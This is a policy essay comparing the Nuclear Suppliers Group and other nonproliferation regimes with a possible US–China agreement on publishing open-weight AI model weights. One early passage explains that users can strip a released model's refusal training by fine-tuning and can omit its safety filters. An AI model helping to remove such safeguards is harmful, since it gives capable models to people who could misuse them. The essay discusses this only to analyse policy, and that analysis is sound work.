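# Nonproliferation regimes as precedents for a US–China agreement on open-weight AI releases

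## Open weights and the four nonproliferation regimes

A nonproliferation regime is an arrangement among states to stop a weapon, or the means of making one, from spreading to new countries or groups. Four of them have shaped the trade in dangerous technology for decades. Governments use the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their controls on nuclear exports, and the Missile Technology Control Regime to coordinate controls on exports of rockets and drones. The Biological Weapons Convention is a treaty that bans germ weapons outright. Resolution 1540, which the United Nations Security Council adopted in 2004, orders every country to keep terrorists from getting nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

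Artificial intelligence now raises a similar worry. Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the US and Chinese governments have both begun to ask what a terrorist could do with a capable one. The two governments have agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, and some researchers want them to discuss open-weight models first. The older regimes are the closest precedents for that idea, since in several of them the United States and a rival power ended up denying the same technology to the same people.

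### What a developer gives away

A large AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that combines them with what the user types. The developer trains the model by running enormous quantities of text through it and adjusting the weights slightly each time to improve its predictions. When training ends, the weights hold what the model has learned. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run or alter the model.

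Even a very large model's weights are easy to carry. Kimi K3, from the Chinese firm Moonshot AI, has at least two trillion weights, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). At one byte per weight, they take up about two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive. Running the model requires much more expensive hardware. Nvidia's Rubin chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, so a user would need about seven chips just to hold the weights. But people can rent such machines, and smaller models run on hardware that one person can own.

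Most people use a model through a company's own website, app or application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests and receive answers. The weights stay on machines that the company controls, so it can read the requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. If it discovers that the model gives dangerous help, it can change the model for every user at once.

In an open-weight release, the developer posts the model's weights on a public site, most often Hugging Face, where anyone may download them. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, writes that open weights appeal to businesses because they give them more control over costs and over where their data goes. He adds that these models are open only to a degree, because a developer can publish weights while keeping its training data private and using a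 licence to restrict what users may do with the model.

Users can also remove most safety features once a model's weights are public. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and add filters that check inputs and outputs. A filter is a separate program, so someone running the model at home can leave it out. The trained refusals are in the weights, but a user can remove them by fine-tuning, which means continuing the training on a small set of new examples. The US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration warned in *Public Safety* that direct access to weights lets people strip safeguards in this way. It conceded that people also get around the safeguards of closed models, but a company running a closed model has a chance to notice and fix the problem.

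The developer also cannot take a release back. If the firm deletes its page, the copies on other people's disks go on working, and each owner can pass them along. A licence can forbid harmful use, but it probably would not deter a terrorist. Blocking a website also does little. China blocks Hugging Face, yet 41 percent of the models downloaded from it come from Chinese companies, as the AI governance researcher Kristy Loke and the computer scientist Stephen Casper note in The Wire China. The decision to publish is therefore the last point at which a firm or a government can be sure of controlling who gets the model. There is little common practice to guide that decision. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, compared the EU, the United States, China and the United Kingdom and found no commonly adopted standards for open-weight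 models.

The most capable open-weight models now come from Chinese firms, and the leading closed ones from American firms. On 3 December 2026 the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka compared them on an index from Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, ahead of the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, with 323. Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest overall, with 368. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the Chinese leader about three months behind the closed frontier. There are exceptions. OpenAI and Google have published weights, and Alibaba offers its large Qwen 4 only as a service. Still, a limit on publishing weights would at present restrict Chinese firms more than American ones.

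### The nuclear bargain and the four regimes

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, underlies much of the system. It lets the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep their weapons, but they promise to pursue disarmament and not to help others acquire nuclear weapons. Every other party promises never to acquire them and accepts safeguards, which are inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In exchange, all parties have a right to civilian nuclear technology and to cooperation in developing it. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

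Article III.2 of the NPT forbids exporters to supply nuclear material, or equipment specially made for producing it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material comes under safeguards. The treaty does not list the equipment. The Nuclear Suppliers Group traces its origins to exporters' attempts to settle what the clause meant and to India's 1974 nuclear test, which showed that a state could turn peaceful technology to explosive use. The missile regime began as further protection against nuclear weapons, covering the rockets that carry them. The Biological Weapons Convention is separate from the NPT but contains a similar bargain, since its members may take part in the fullest possible exchange of biological equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes.

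| | Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) | Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) | Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) | Resolution 1540 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | Founded 1975; first guidelines 1978 | 1987 | Open for signature 1972; in force 1975 | 2004 |
| Legal form | Informal guidelines | Informal guidelines | Treaty | Binding Security Council resolution |
| What it restricts | Exports of nuclear material, reactors, fuel plants and related dual-use goods | Exports of rockets and drones, above all those able to carry 500 kg for 300 km, and of their parts and technology | Development, production, stockpiling and transfer of biological weapons | Help with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery |
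| Against whom | Chiefly states without nuclear weapons that have not accepted full safeguards | Any buyer, inside or outside the regime | The members themselves, and anyone they might supply | Non-state actors |
| Participants today | 48 governments | 35 governments | 189 or 190 states | All 193 UN members |
| United States | Founder | Founder | Original party and depositary | Voted in favour |
| Soviet Union or Russia | Soviet Union a founder; Russia takes part | Soviet Union absent; Russia joined in 1995 | Soviet Union an original party; Russia a depositary | Russia voted in favour |
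| China | Joined in 2004 | Outside; has agreed to apply the guidelines | Joined in 1984 | Voted in favour |

The groups in the first two columns are informal in that neither rests on a treaty or has a formal secretariat. Each government writes the common guidelines into its own export law and decides for itself whether to grant a licence. The MTCR has no means of verifying compliance, and its members consult one another when doubts arise. A treaty is more binding, but only on the states that join it. The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to impose duties on every UN member, including those with no vote on the text.

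Sources differ on the number of parties to the biological convention. *Biological Weapons Convention*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), lists 189, while *Biological weapons and health security threats*, from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, gives 190 after Comoros and Kiribati joined in 2025. China drew on the missile regime's guidelines and list of controlled items when it wrote its own export rules, according to *The Missile Technology Control Regime* (2011), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. It also applied for membership, but the members turned it away in 2004. *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) stopped updating in April 2026, still describes the application as under review.

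The four regimes in the table differ in their targets and in the rivalry between their participants, and both differences matter for any comparison with AI. Only Resolution 1540 mainly targets terrorists. The nuclear and missile groups formed because their members feared that more states would acquire these weapons, and although the biological convention forbids helping "anyone", its members were chiefly giving up weapons of their own. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined the nuclear group and the biological convention at the start. Seven allied industrial countries set up the missile regime without the Soviet Union, and China joined the biological convention twelve years after it opened and the nuclear group almost thirty years after it formed. So the direct evidence that two hostile powers can design such controls together comes mostly from US–Soviet cooperation in the 1970s.

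### The argument by precedent

The case for a US–China arrangement on open weights can be set out in four steps.

1. Rival states have several times agreed to keep a weapons technology from others while they went on competing with each other.
2. They could agree because each expected to be worse off if the technology spread, whoever had supplied it.
3. The United States and China both fear that non-state actors, meaning people or groups who act under no state's lawful authority, will use capable AI models to do great harm.
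4. The two might therefore agree on which weights their firms may publish.

The fear in the third step concerns weapons-relevant capability, meaning a model's ability to give real help with biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, or with destructive cyberattacks. Some evidence suggests that the US and Chinese governments share this fear. When China proposed export controls on advanced model weights in October 2026, its Commerce Ministry cited the risk that non-state actors would use the technology to attack critical infrastructure, defence industries and government systems. American media reported that misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors was on the agenda when Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in 2026, though neither government has confirmed it. Loke and Casper reach a similar conclusion without relying on the old regimes. They argue that open weights suit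 two governments that distrust each other, because each can download and test the other's models.

A US–China agreement on open-weight releases need not be a treaty, or even a bargain. In an earlier understanding, each country said that humans would keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, neither country made its restraint conditional on the other's. Each thought the policy wise for its own reasons, and the two negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

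The argument could still fail. Beijing may have stated only some of its motives. The Commerce Ministry wants to add AI models to a catalogue that, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), has in recent years been a list of technologies that give China leverage over the rest of the world, such as rare-earth processing. A government that restricts weights to gain leverage has no particular reason to coordinate with its main competitor. Even if Beijing's fear is sincere, the two governments may fear different things. The dangers that the ministry named, as The Straits Times reported them, do not include a biological weapon.

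The fear may also be exaggerated. The relevant measure is uplift, meaning how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with the tools already available, which include textbooks, search engines and closed models. If uplift is small, neither government has much reason to stop its firms from publishing. If it is large, the two governments still have to agree on the measured level of capability above which the restriction applies, and on who does the measuring.

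These methods are also awkward to apply to publishing. Under the nuclear and missile guidelines, a firm asks permission to ship an item on an agreed control list to a particular customer, and an official can ask what the customer wants it for. An open-weight release has no particular customer. Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that once strong models run on local hardware, nobody can detect misuse or verify the end use, so an approach modelled on nuclear safeguards no longer suffices. Export law also has a public-domain exemption for information already published, and China's draft contains a version of it, which raises the question of whether a firm could escape the rule by publishing.

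Export restraints also depend on who else can supply the technology. In AI, a supplier is a state, or a firm under its control, that can train and release a capable model. One capable supplier that stays outside the restraint, a holdout, can undo much of the others' effort, because people who cannot get the item from a member will get it from the holdout. Exporters in the member states will then cite this foreign availability and ask why they should lose the sale. The nuclear group has faced this problem for decades. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea have nuclear programmes but remain outside the group, as Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance* records. In AI, the United States and China are the obvious pair to start with. US law can reach Hugging Face and the American cloud companies but has little or no reach over developers and data centres abroad,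 which is why an essay in Tech Policy Press, *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, calls for cooperation with China in particular. Whether two countries would be enough depends on how soon developers elsewhere can build equally capable models.

Commercial interest also works against an agreement. ChinaTalk observes that Chinese companies have given up revenue to publish their weights and have won users and trust around the world in return. By restricting releases, Beijing would limit one of its firms' main advantages over American competitors. The nuclear exporters also had reactors to sell, and they still agreed on conditions of sale. But the NPT offered recipient countries access to civilian technology in return for their restraint. Businesses in India and elsewhere already build on models from DeepSeek and Alibaba that they can download and run themselves.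 A US–China agreement to withhold the strongest weights would deny those businesses future versions, and neither government has yet said what they would get in exchange.

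## Why rivals agree to deny a technology to others

A government that refuses to sell a dangerous technology gives up income and may lose the customer to a rival. In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union both accepted these drawbacks, even as they competed for influence across most of the world. To explain this, some political scientists stress the harm that new nuclear states did to both superpowers, and others stress the market in which aspiring nuclear states looked for suppliers.

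### Collusion between enemies

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman developed the first explanation in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015). One common view of the regime around the Non-Proliferation Treaty is that it is a grand bargain, in which most countries willingly agree not to build nuclear weapons in exchange for civilian technology. Another is that it is a cartel, through which the states with the bomb force everyone else to go without. Coe and Vaynman built a game-theoretic model, meaning a mathematical account of what each government would do given what it expects the others to do, and concluded that the regime needs both willing compliance and coercion. Some countries will not comply unless the superpowers coerce them, but coercion takes so many resources that the superpowers can sustain it only if most countries comply willingly.

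The superpowers also have to coordinate their pressure on other states. If Washington cuts off aid to an ally that is working on a bomb and Moscow then offers help, Washington loses the ally, which may still get its bomb. The historian Thomas Maddux (2017), in *Article Review Forum 68*, a collection of scholars' responses to articles, describes this collusion as a way to share the burden of enforcement and to stop either side from exploiting the other.

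Coe and Vaynman trace the motive to the effect nuclear weapons had already had on the superpowers' alliances. France tested a bomb in 1960 and left NATO's military command in 1966. China tested one in 1964, after falling out with Moscow. Both superpowers thus had reason to think an ally with its own bomb would be harder to control.

Coe and Vaynman examined the negotiation and enforcement of the treaty and compiled a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply. They report that the reactions fit the model and conclude, contrary to earlier studies, that the regime substantially reduced proliferation. Leopoldo Nuti, a reviewer in Maddux's forum, questions their account of the motive. He gives more weight to Soviet fears about a nuclear-armed West Germany and to the Soviet Union's gradual rise to strategic parity, which left each superpower vulnerable to the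 other and gave both a reason to stabilise Europe. If he is right, the cooperation owed much to conditions in Europe in the 1960s and is a weaker guide to how other rivals would behave.

### Competition between sellers

The second explanation comes from the political scientist Eliza Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*. She divides the market into suppliers, buyers, and the great powers that try to regulate the trade, which she calls thwarters. When many suppliers compete, a buyer can use their rival offers to get a lower price, a better reactor and looser rules on its use. A supplier that insists on strict inspections risks losing the contract to one that does not. Gheorghe calculates that a buyer with ten potential suppliers can arrange 210 different four-way bidding contests, while a buyer with two suppliers can arrange only one contest.

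The great powers can limit this competition by organising a cartel, whose members refuse to sell the most dangerous items and attach the same conditions to the rest. In the nuclear trade the most dangerous items are enrichment and reprocessing plants, which produce the uranium or plutonium for a bomb. Gheorghe argues that a cartel is strongest when there is a single great power and weakest when there are several. When there are two or more, it also weakens as their rivalry intensifies.

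India's early nuclear programme developed before any such cartel existed. In July 1955 Homi Bhabha, who ran it, accepted an invitation to Moscow just as the United States was arranging to set up a research reactor near Bombay. Indian officials later told the Americans about the benefits the Soviets could provide. Britain and France also competed for Indian business, though both were in NATO. Britain supplied a better reactor design than France had offered and gave India more control over it. India refused to put the imported facilities under international safeguards. Its 1974 test used plutonium from a Canadian reactor, extracted with reprocessing technology of American origin.

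South Korea tried something similar and failed. In the early 1970s it sought heavy-water reactors from Canada and a reprocessing plant from France. The United States got France to promise to withdraw in return for compensation, and Canada threatened to withhold its reactors. Washington also threatened to stop funding the reactors it had already sold to Seoul, which began to back down in January 1976. Gheorghe counts this as a success for the cartel, since the Nuclear Suppliers Group was forming at the time. But in her account most of the pressure came from Washington and fell on its own ally and friendly suppliers, so the case is better evidence of American leverage than of cooperation with Moscow.

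Her broader evidence is a record of the nuclear trade from 1939 to 2014, covering the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants. She compares this trade with when countries acquired the bomb. Of the ten countries that have had nuclear weapons, seven acquired them between 1945 and 1974 and two more between 1975 and 1990. From 1991 to 2014 only North Korea joined them, while South Africa gave its weapons up. The pattern fits her theory, but there are only ten cases, and the first seven include the United States and the Soviet Union, which no cartel of theirs could have stopped.

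Gheorghe also leaves aside why countries want the bomb, so weaker demand could explain some of the decline. But demand had clearly not disappeared by the late 1970s. She counts twelve countries that, between 1975 and 1980, either sought nuclear weapons or had or sought the means to build them at short notice.

### Whether rivalry prevents cooperation

Coe and Vaynman agree with Gheorghe that cooperation between the superpowers slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, but they disagree about why the superpowers cooperated. Gheorghe holds that they could form a cartel in 1975 because their rivalry had eased, while Coe and Vaynman argue that they colluded because both had seen proliferation harm their alliances. On Gheorghe's account, intense rivalry between the United States and China would itself be an obstacle to an agreement, and she expects cooperation to weaken as more great powers compete.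 Coe and Vaynman's account implies that the two countries could cooperate despite their rivalry, as long as both expect to lose when the technology spreads.

The later Cold War counts somewhat against Gheorghe's argument. She quotes the nuclear analyst Mark Hibbs, who wrote that the superpowers ran the suppliers' group "without interruption" throughout the Cold War. That includes the early 1980s, when relations were very bad after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but Gheorghe treats 1975 to 1990 as a single period of mild rivalry. Still, it may be easier to keep an existing group going through a crisis than to found one during it.

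They also disagree about what restrained the other countries. Gheorghe calls the suppliers' group the key instrument because countries that could not buy enrichment or reprocessing plants mostly could not build a bomb. Coe and Vaynman argue that denial alone would not have been enough, because coercing everyone would have been too great a burden for the superpowers. The South Korean case partly supports both views. Seoul lost its French supplier, but it also wanted to keep its American-financed reactors.

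### A supplier's choice in numbers

A simple calculation shows why competition makes suppliers sell things they would prefer nobody to have. Suppose a supplier gains *g* by supplying an item and suffers harm *d* if the recipient acquires it. Let *q* be the chance that the recipient gets it elsewhere after a refusal. Selling leaves the supplier with *g* − *d*, while refusing leaves it with an expected loss of *q* × *d*. A supplier therefore does better by refusing when (1 − *q*) × *d* is greater than *g*. The illustrative figures below use *d* = 100 and *g* = 10, in arbitrary units.

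| Chance of getting it elsewhere (*q*) | Harm that refusal prevents, (1 − *q*) × *d* | Gain from supplying (*g*) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | Supply |
| 0.95 | 5 | 10 | Supply |
| 0.2 | 80 | 10 | Refuse |

In the second row, the supplier sells even though the item will do it ten times as much harm as the sale is worth, because refusing would prevent that harm only one time in twenty. Selling and refusing are equally good at *q* = 0.9.

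Now suppose that only two countries can supply the item and each is almost certain that the other will sell, so *q* is 0.95 for both. Both sell, and each ends up with 10 − 100, or −90. If they agree to refuse, the recipient might still build or steal the item. If the chance of that is, say, 0.2, then *q* falls to 0.2 and each country's expected loss is only 20. Neither has a reason to break the agreement while it believes that the other is keeping it, since selling would turn an expected loss of 20 into a certain loss of 90.

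The two countries do not have to trust each other very much. If each thinks there is a chance *p* that the other will secretly sell, *q* becomes 0.2 + 0.8*p*. Restraint is still the better choice as long as *p* is below 0.875. If the sale is worth 50 instead of 10, that limit falls to 0.375, so the countries need to trust each other more when a sale is worth more.

The agreement fails if one party has little to fear. A supplier that would suffer a harm of only 10 weighs an expected harm of 0.8 × 10 = 8 against a gain of 10, so it sells whatever the other does. A third supplier that sells freely outside the agreement can also ruin it by pushing *q* back to 0.95 for the two members. The calculation leaves out factors such as the political influence that comes with a sale, unless *g* includes it. It also treats access as all or nothing, although a refusal may only delay it.

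### Cooperation in practice

In August 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that its satellites had found apparent preparations for a nuclear test in South Africa's Kalahari Desert. American intelligence examined the site and agreed. The United States and its allies had influence over South Africa that Moscow largely lacked. They pressed its government, which promised not to test and abandoned the site. Sarah Bidgood and William Potter cover the episode in *Once and Future Partners* (2018), a volume on US–Soviet cooperation against proliferation.

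Moscow gave up little by issuing the warning, however, because South Africa was not a Soviet ally and had close ties to the West. Despite the warning, South Africa went on to build a small nuclear arsenal, which it later dismantled.

Denial is harder to sustain when a superpower needs the country that is building the bomb. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the United States wanted Pakistan's help, which raised *g* in the calculation. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, said that Washington still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being", as Hal Brands recalls in Maddux's forum. Nuti writes more generally that both the White House and the Kremlin put Cold War strategy ahead of nonproliferation when the two conflicted.

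Russia's policy has changed in a similar way, according to *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, a January 2026 brief from the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank. Russia helped negotiate the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran and supported UN sanctions against North Korea. This cooperation faltered after the United States left the Iran agreement in 2018 and largely collapsed after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Russia now buys arms from both countries and resists pressure on them. The brief argues that all three nuclear superpowers would still gain from cooperating. That may be true, but Russia has so far put its immediate need for weapons first.

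### Five conditions for agreement

The calculation and the nuclear cases suggest five conditions that make an agreement between rivals more likely.

1. There are few capable suppliers. Iran and North Korea both obtained enrichment technology from Pakistan, which was outside the suppliers' group.
2. Every supplier expects to lose if the technology spreads. The losses need not be equal, but each must be larger than what the supplier would gain by selling. This has to hold even when the recipient is a friend.
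3. The suppliers can identify the item. Nuclear exporters could single out enrichment and reprocessing plants and go on selling reactors under inspection, so the restriction did not end their trade.
4. Breaches are visible. If a supplier could sell secretly, its partners would have to assume a higher *q*. A reprocessing plant or a test site is large enough that others have a fair chance of noticing it.
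5. The countries that go without get something in return. Coe and Vaynman argue that enforcement is affordable only on this condition. The Ford administration likewise doubted that it could simply deny South Korea a reprocessing plant, and it first proposed a shared multinational one.

An agreement does not need to meet all five conditions equally well. If the harm is very large compared with the gain, for instance, the parties can tolerate a greater risk of secret sales. The first two conditions are probably the hardest to do without.

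### When the recipient is a terrorist

Except for Resolution 1540, the regimes originally dealt with states, and both theories do too. Gheorghe counts only governments as suppliers, reasoning that a firm needs its government's approval to export nuclear technology. AI developers have usually decided for themselves whether to publish weights, so a government would first have to gain similar control over its own firms.

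The second condition for agreement is easier to meet when the concern is terrorism. The United States had a strategic reason to tolerate Pakistan's bomb, but it is hard to think of a reason for Washington or Beijing to want a terrorist group to have a biological weapon. Still, a group might threaten only one of the two countries, and the other would then have less to lose. This is more likely with a cyberattack than with a contagious disease, which could spread to both.

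The fifth condition is harder to apply. The United States could bargain with South Korea because it had reactors, funding and an alliance to lose. A terrorist group has nothing comparable to lose and would not give up its aims in exchange for civilian technology. An agreement would instead have to compensate the businesses and researchers who would lose access to the same models. Their cooperation would not stop the terrorist group, but without it their governments might support a holdout supplier.

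Secret use is also harder to detect, because a small group could run a model on rented computers or its own hardware, whereas a state's bomb programme needs large plants and perhaps a test site. An open-weight release is public, so each government would know at once if the other's firms had broken the agreement, but by then it would be too late to withdraw the model. Pakistan's enrichment technology reached a few countries, but the suppliers' group could still deny it to others. A published model is available to every group that can download it, which raises *q* to nearly 1 for all of them at once.

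## The Nuclear Suppliers Group: competing sellers agree on a list

On 18 May 1974 India set off a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert and called it a peaceful experiment. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a Canadian reactor meant for peaceful research, which used heavy water provided by the United States. No inspectors checked what India did with the spent fuel. Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, a history based on British government files, says this was partly because Canada had agreed to the transfer before the IAEA existed.

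A month after the test, Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, admitted to Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy" too. When the minister asked how they could stop the next buyer, Kissinger apparently had no answer (record of the conversation in William Burr, *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative*, National Security Archive, 2014). Yet by the end of 1975 seven competing exporters, including the Soviet Union, had agreed on a list of nuclear goods and on common conditions for selling them.

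### What the sellers were competing for

In the mid-1970s several suppliers competed to sell nuclear power stations abroad. Some buyers also wanted an enrichment or reprocessing plant, and a seller willing to include one had an advantage. In June 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil up to eight power reactors along with enrichment and reprocessing technology. American firms could not match the offer because the US government would not let them export enrichment or reprocessing plants. France was arranging to sell reprocessing plants to Pakistan and South Korea.

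Sellers could also bargain away safeguards. American officials thought West Germany's safeguards on its sale to Brazil were too loose. Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, complained to Kissinger in October 1975 about "crass business interests" that considered the spread of nuclear weapons unstoppable and so went ahead with their sales.

Exporters had already tried to coordinate twice. The first attempt was a Western Suppliers Group that met in the 1960s, according to work by the historian Isabelle Anstey that Stewart cites. Its members came to understand the problem better but set up no joint controls, and France insisted on judging each sale separately. After the NPT opened for signature, exporters formed the Zangger Committee to work out which goods the treaty covered. The committee produced a "trigger list" of goods whose export triggers a requirement for IAEA safeguards.

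The Zangger list did not cover technology, meaning designs and know-how, and France was not on the committee because it had refused to sign the NPT. Even before the Indian test, American officials worried that other exporters would ignore the list if they expected France to sell the same goods without safeguards.

### Washington, Moscow and Paris

A State Department paper of July 1974 explained why the United States cared about the spread of nuclear weapons. It would make nuclear war more likely and reduce American influence, and new nuclear states or "even subnational groups" might threaten the United States itself. Terrorism was therefore part of the American reasoning from the beginning, although the paper was mostly about states. The 1975 guidelines addressed theft by requiring buyers to guard their nuclear material and plants.

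On 2 August 1974, Kissinger decided to go ahead with a suppliers' project and to approach Moscow and Paris first, according to *The Secretary's Analytical Staff Meeting on Non-Proliferation* (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1974). He argued that other countries should share the work, because any new nuclear state would threaten fifty of them before it threatened the United States. His advisers offered him a choice between a large public conference and a discreet meeting of the most advanced nuclear exporters. He chose the small meeting, where agreement would be easier to reach.

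The Soviet Union had less at stake commercially, since it was not yet a major exporter. It had co-sponsored the NPT, kept to its norms when it sold nuclear goods, and made its East European customers return their spent fuel. The Americans assumed it should take part from the start but were unsure how it would feel as the only communist state among American allies. They planned to reassure Moscow that the group could later admit Soviet allies. By December 1974 Moscow had agreed to attend, as had Britain and Canada, while West Germany was still waiting for France.

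The American files contain little about Moscow's motives, but its conduct fits the fear of a nuclear-armed West Germany that Nuti stresses. Moscow still valued the group in 1977, when the Soviet Union, Britain and West Germany all wanted the meetings to continue and others were ready to let them lapse.

France was harder to persuade. Its diplomats feared that countries without nuclear industries would accuse it of joining a cartel, and that the other suppliers would isolate it and press it to accept their policies. But Kissinger's advisers saw reasons for France to cooperate. It wanted to protect its status as a nuclear power and its investment in enrichment, and it depended on the United States for highly enriched uranium. Its president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, had also become more worried about proliferation than the Americans realised.

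West Germany would not join without France, and Japan was unlikely to, so Paris could set conditions. In April 1975 Kissinger accepted three of them in a letter to the French foreign minister. The group would decide by consensus, its decisions would not apply to contracts already signed, and its meetings would be informal and confidential. French officials had predicted that the result would be the least common denominator, and the American negotiator George Vest agreed that such talks naturally led to this.

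The seven suppliers (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan) met in London on 25 April 1975. They soon agreed on a list of goods but not on how much of the buyer's nuclear industry the safeguards should cover. Canada wanted full-scope safeguards, under which a buyer would have to open all its nuclear facilities to inspection, including any it had built itself. Britain estimated that four of the seven favoured this and that two more would accept it if France did. France refused because full-scope safeguards would impose the obligations of a treaty it had rejected. It proposed safeguards only on the exported facilities and the material produced in them. Kissinger would not risk losing France over the issue.

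The guidelines of November 1975 therefore allowed sales to a country that kept other nuclear plants closed to inspectors. A proposal to require supplier involvement in enrichment and reprocessing plants became only a recommendation. But France and West Germany had committed themselves to restraint in selling such plants, and Vest thought that the guidelines closed many loopholes. He also recognised that they could not stop a country from developing the technology on its own.

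Because existing contracts were protected, the West German sale to Brazil and the French sale to Pakistan remained subjects for bilateral talks. France gave up the Pakistani plant under American pressure. West Germany kept its Brazilian contract, although Brazil never built most of what it had ordered. Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* reviews both cases, along with those of South Korea and Iran, and concludes that optimism about the United States' ability to dissuade other countries is misplaced. That conclusion fits Brazil better than South Korea, which did give way.

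### The rules

In January 1978 the United States, the Soviet Union, France and five other governments sent the IAEA similar letters about their export policies, as recorded in the agency's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (1978). The agency published the guidelines the next month on behalf of fifteen governments in all. The members hoped publication would answer the charge that they were a secret cartel, and exporting firms also needed to know the rules.

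The guidelines now have two parts. Part 1 covers goods made specially for nuclear use, and Part 2 covers dual-use goods, meaning ordinary industrial products that could also help to make a bomb. The IAEA's *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016) contains a revision of Part 1, and its *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Kazakhstan* (2019) contains a revision of Part 2.

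| | Part 1: trigger list | Part 2: dual-use list |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 1975 | 1992 |
| Examples | Reactors, nuclear fuel, heavy water, enrichment and reprocessing plants | Some machine tools, high-strength fibres and inverters |
| Main condition | Since 1992, a buyer without recognised nuclear weapons must have IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities | No use in nuclear explosives or uninspected nuclear plants, and no unacceptable risk of diversion |
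| Promise required | The buyer's government rules out any use in a nuclear explosive | The end user states the purpose and location and rules out the forbidden uses |
| Passing the goods on | The next recipient must give the same promises; the most sensitive goods also need the supplier's consent | The supplier's consent, if the buyer's country does not follow the guidelines |

Both parts cover technology and software as well as hardware, though not information already in the public domain.

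An order for inverters shows how the rules work. Factories and lifts use inverters to control the frequency of the current that drives electric motors, but certain high-frequency models can also drive the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Suppose a company in a member state receives an order for a hundred inverters from a textile firm in a country outside the group.

1. The company and its government decide which rules apply. An inverter designed specially for centrifuges falls under Part 1. A general-purpose model falls under Part 2 if it meets the list's technical limits, which include an output frequency of at least 600 hertz. Even an unlisted model needs a licence if the buyer may intend it for a nuclear explosive. Assume that Part 2 applies here.
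2. The textile firm states in writing what it will do with the inverters and where it will install them. It also promises that neither the inverters nor copies of them will go into a bomb programme or an uninspected nuclear plant.
3. Officials consider whether the order makes sense. They ask whether a textile mill needs such high frequencies, whether the buyer has a record of secret purchasing and whether its country accepts safeguards. They also check whether another member has refused to supply the same buyer.
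4. Because the buyer's country does not follow the guidelines, the supplier needs an assurance that nobody will send the inverters on to a third country without its consent.
5. The government decides for itself whether to grant the licence. If it refuses, it sends the other members a denial notice, so that they know about the buyer before they receive a similar order.
6. The textile firm may then try a competitor in another member state. That government can see the notice and ask why the sale was refused. The published guidelines do not forbid it to approve the order anyway.

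The group introduced denial notices with its dual-use rules in 1992. Members soon complained that the notices arrived too late, and the group moved towards sharing them by computer. The notices cannot stop a determined rival from selling, but it can no longer claim that it did not know about the denial. Under Part 1, members should also be especially cautious about sensitive exports to a country whose companies have active denial notices from more than one government.

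The conditions are stricter for an enrichment or reprocessing plant. In 2011 the group agreed that members should not sell one unless the buyer's country belongs to the NPT, complies with its safeguards and follows the group's guidelines, among other criteria. The supplier must consult the other members before it begins the transfer. It should also try to deliver enrichment equipment in a form that the buyer cannot copy.

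If a buyer breaks its promises, for instance by exploding a nuclear device, the suppliers should consult promptly, consider suspending sales and agree on a response, which may include ending all nuclear trade with the buyer. These texts contain no comparable procedure or penalty for a member that sells in breach of the guidelines. Other members can object, but the texts don't allow them to expel or fine the offender. Changes to Part 1 need unanimous consent, so any member can block the others from tightening it.

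### Fourteen years without a meeting

The group expanded to fifteen members, but after September 1977 the full group did not meet again until March 1991. Jimmy Carter, who became US president in January 1977, reversed Kissinger's approach and pressed for full-scope safeguards. France and West Germany still objected, and France talked of leaving. Carter was also more interested in stopping reprocessing than in general export rules. His administration started an international study of the nuclear fuel cycle. Joseph Nye, the official in charge, later told Stewart that the study had kicked the safeguards question "into the long grass".

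During those years Pakistan bought much of what it needed for its centrifuges by ordering ordinary industrial parts instead of specially designed nuclear equipment, which was already under export controls. (The head of its enrichment programme, A. Q. Khan, later sold the technology to other countries.) As early as 1976 British officials knew that Pakistan might be looking for inverters. Because the suppliers' group had stopped meeting, Britain imposed its own controls on inverters in 1978 and asked other governments individually to do the same.

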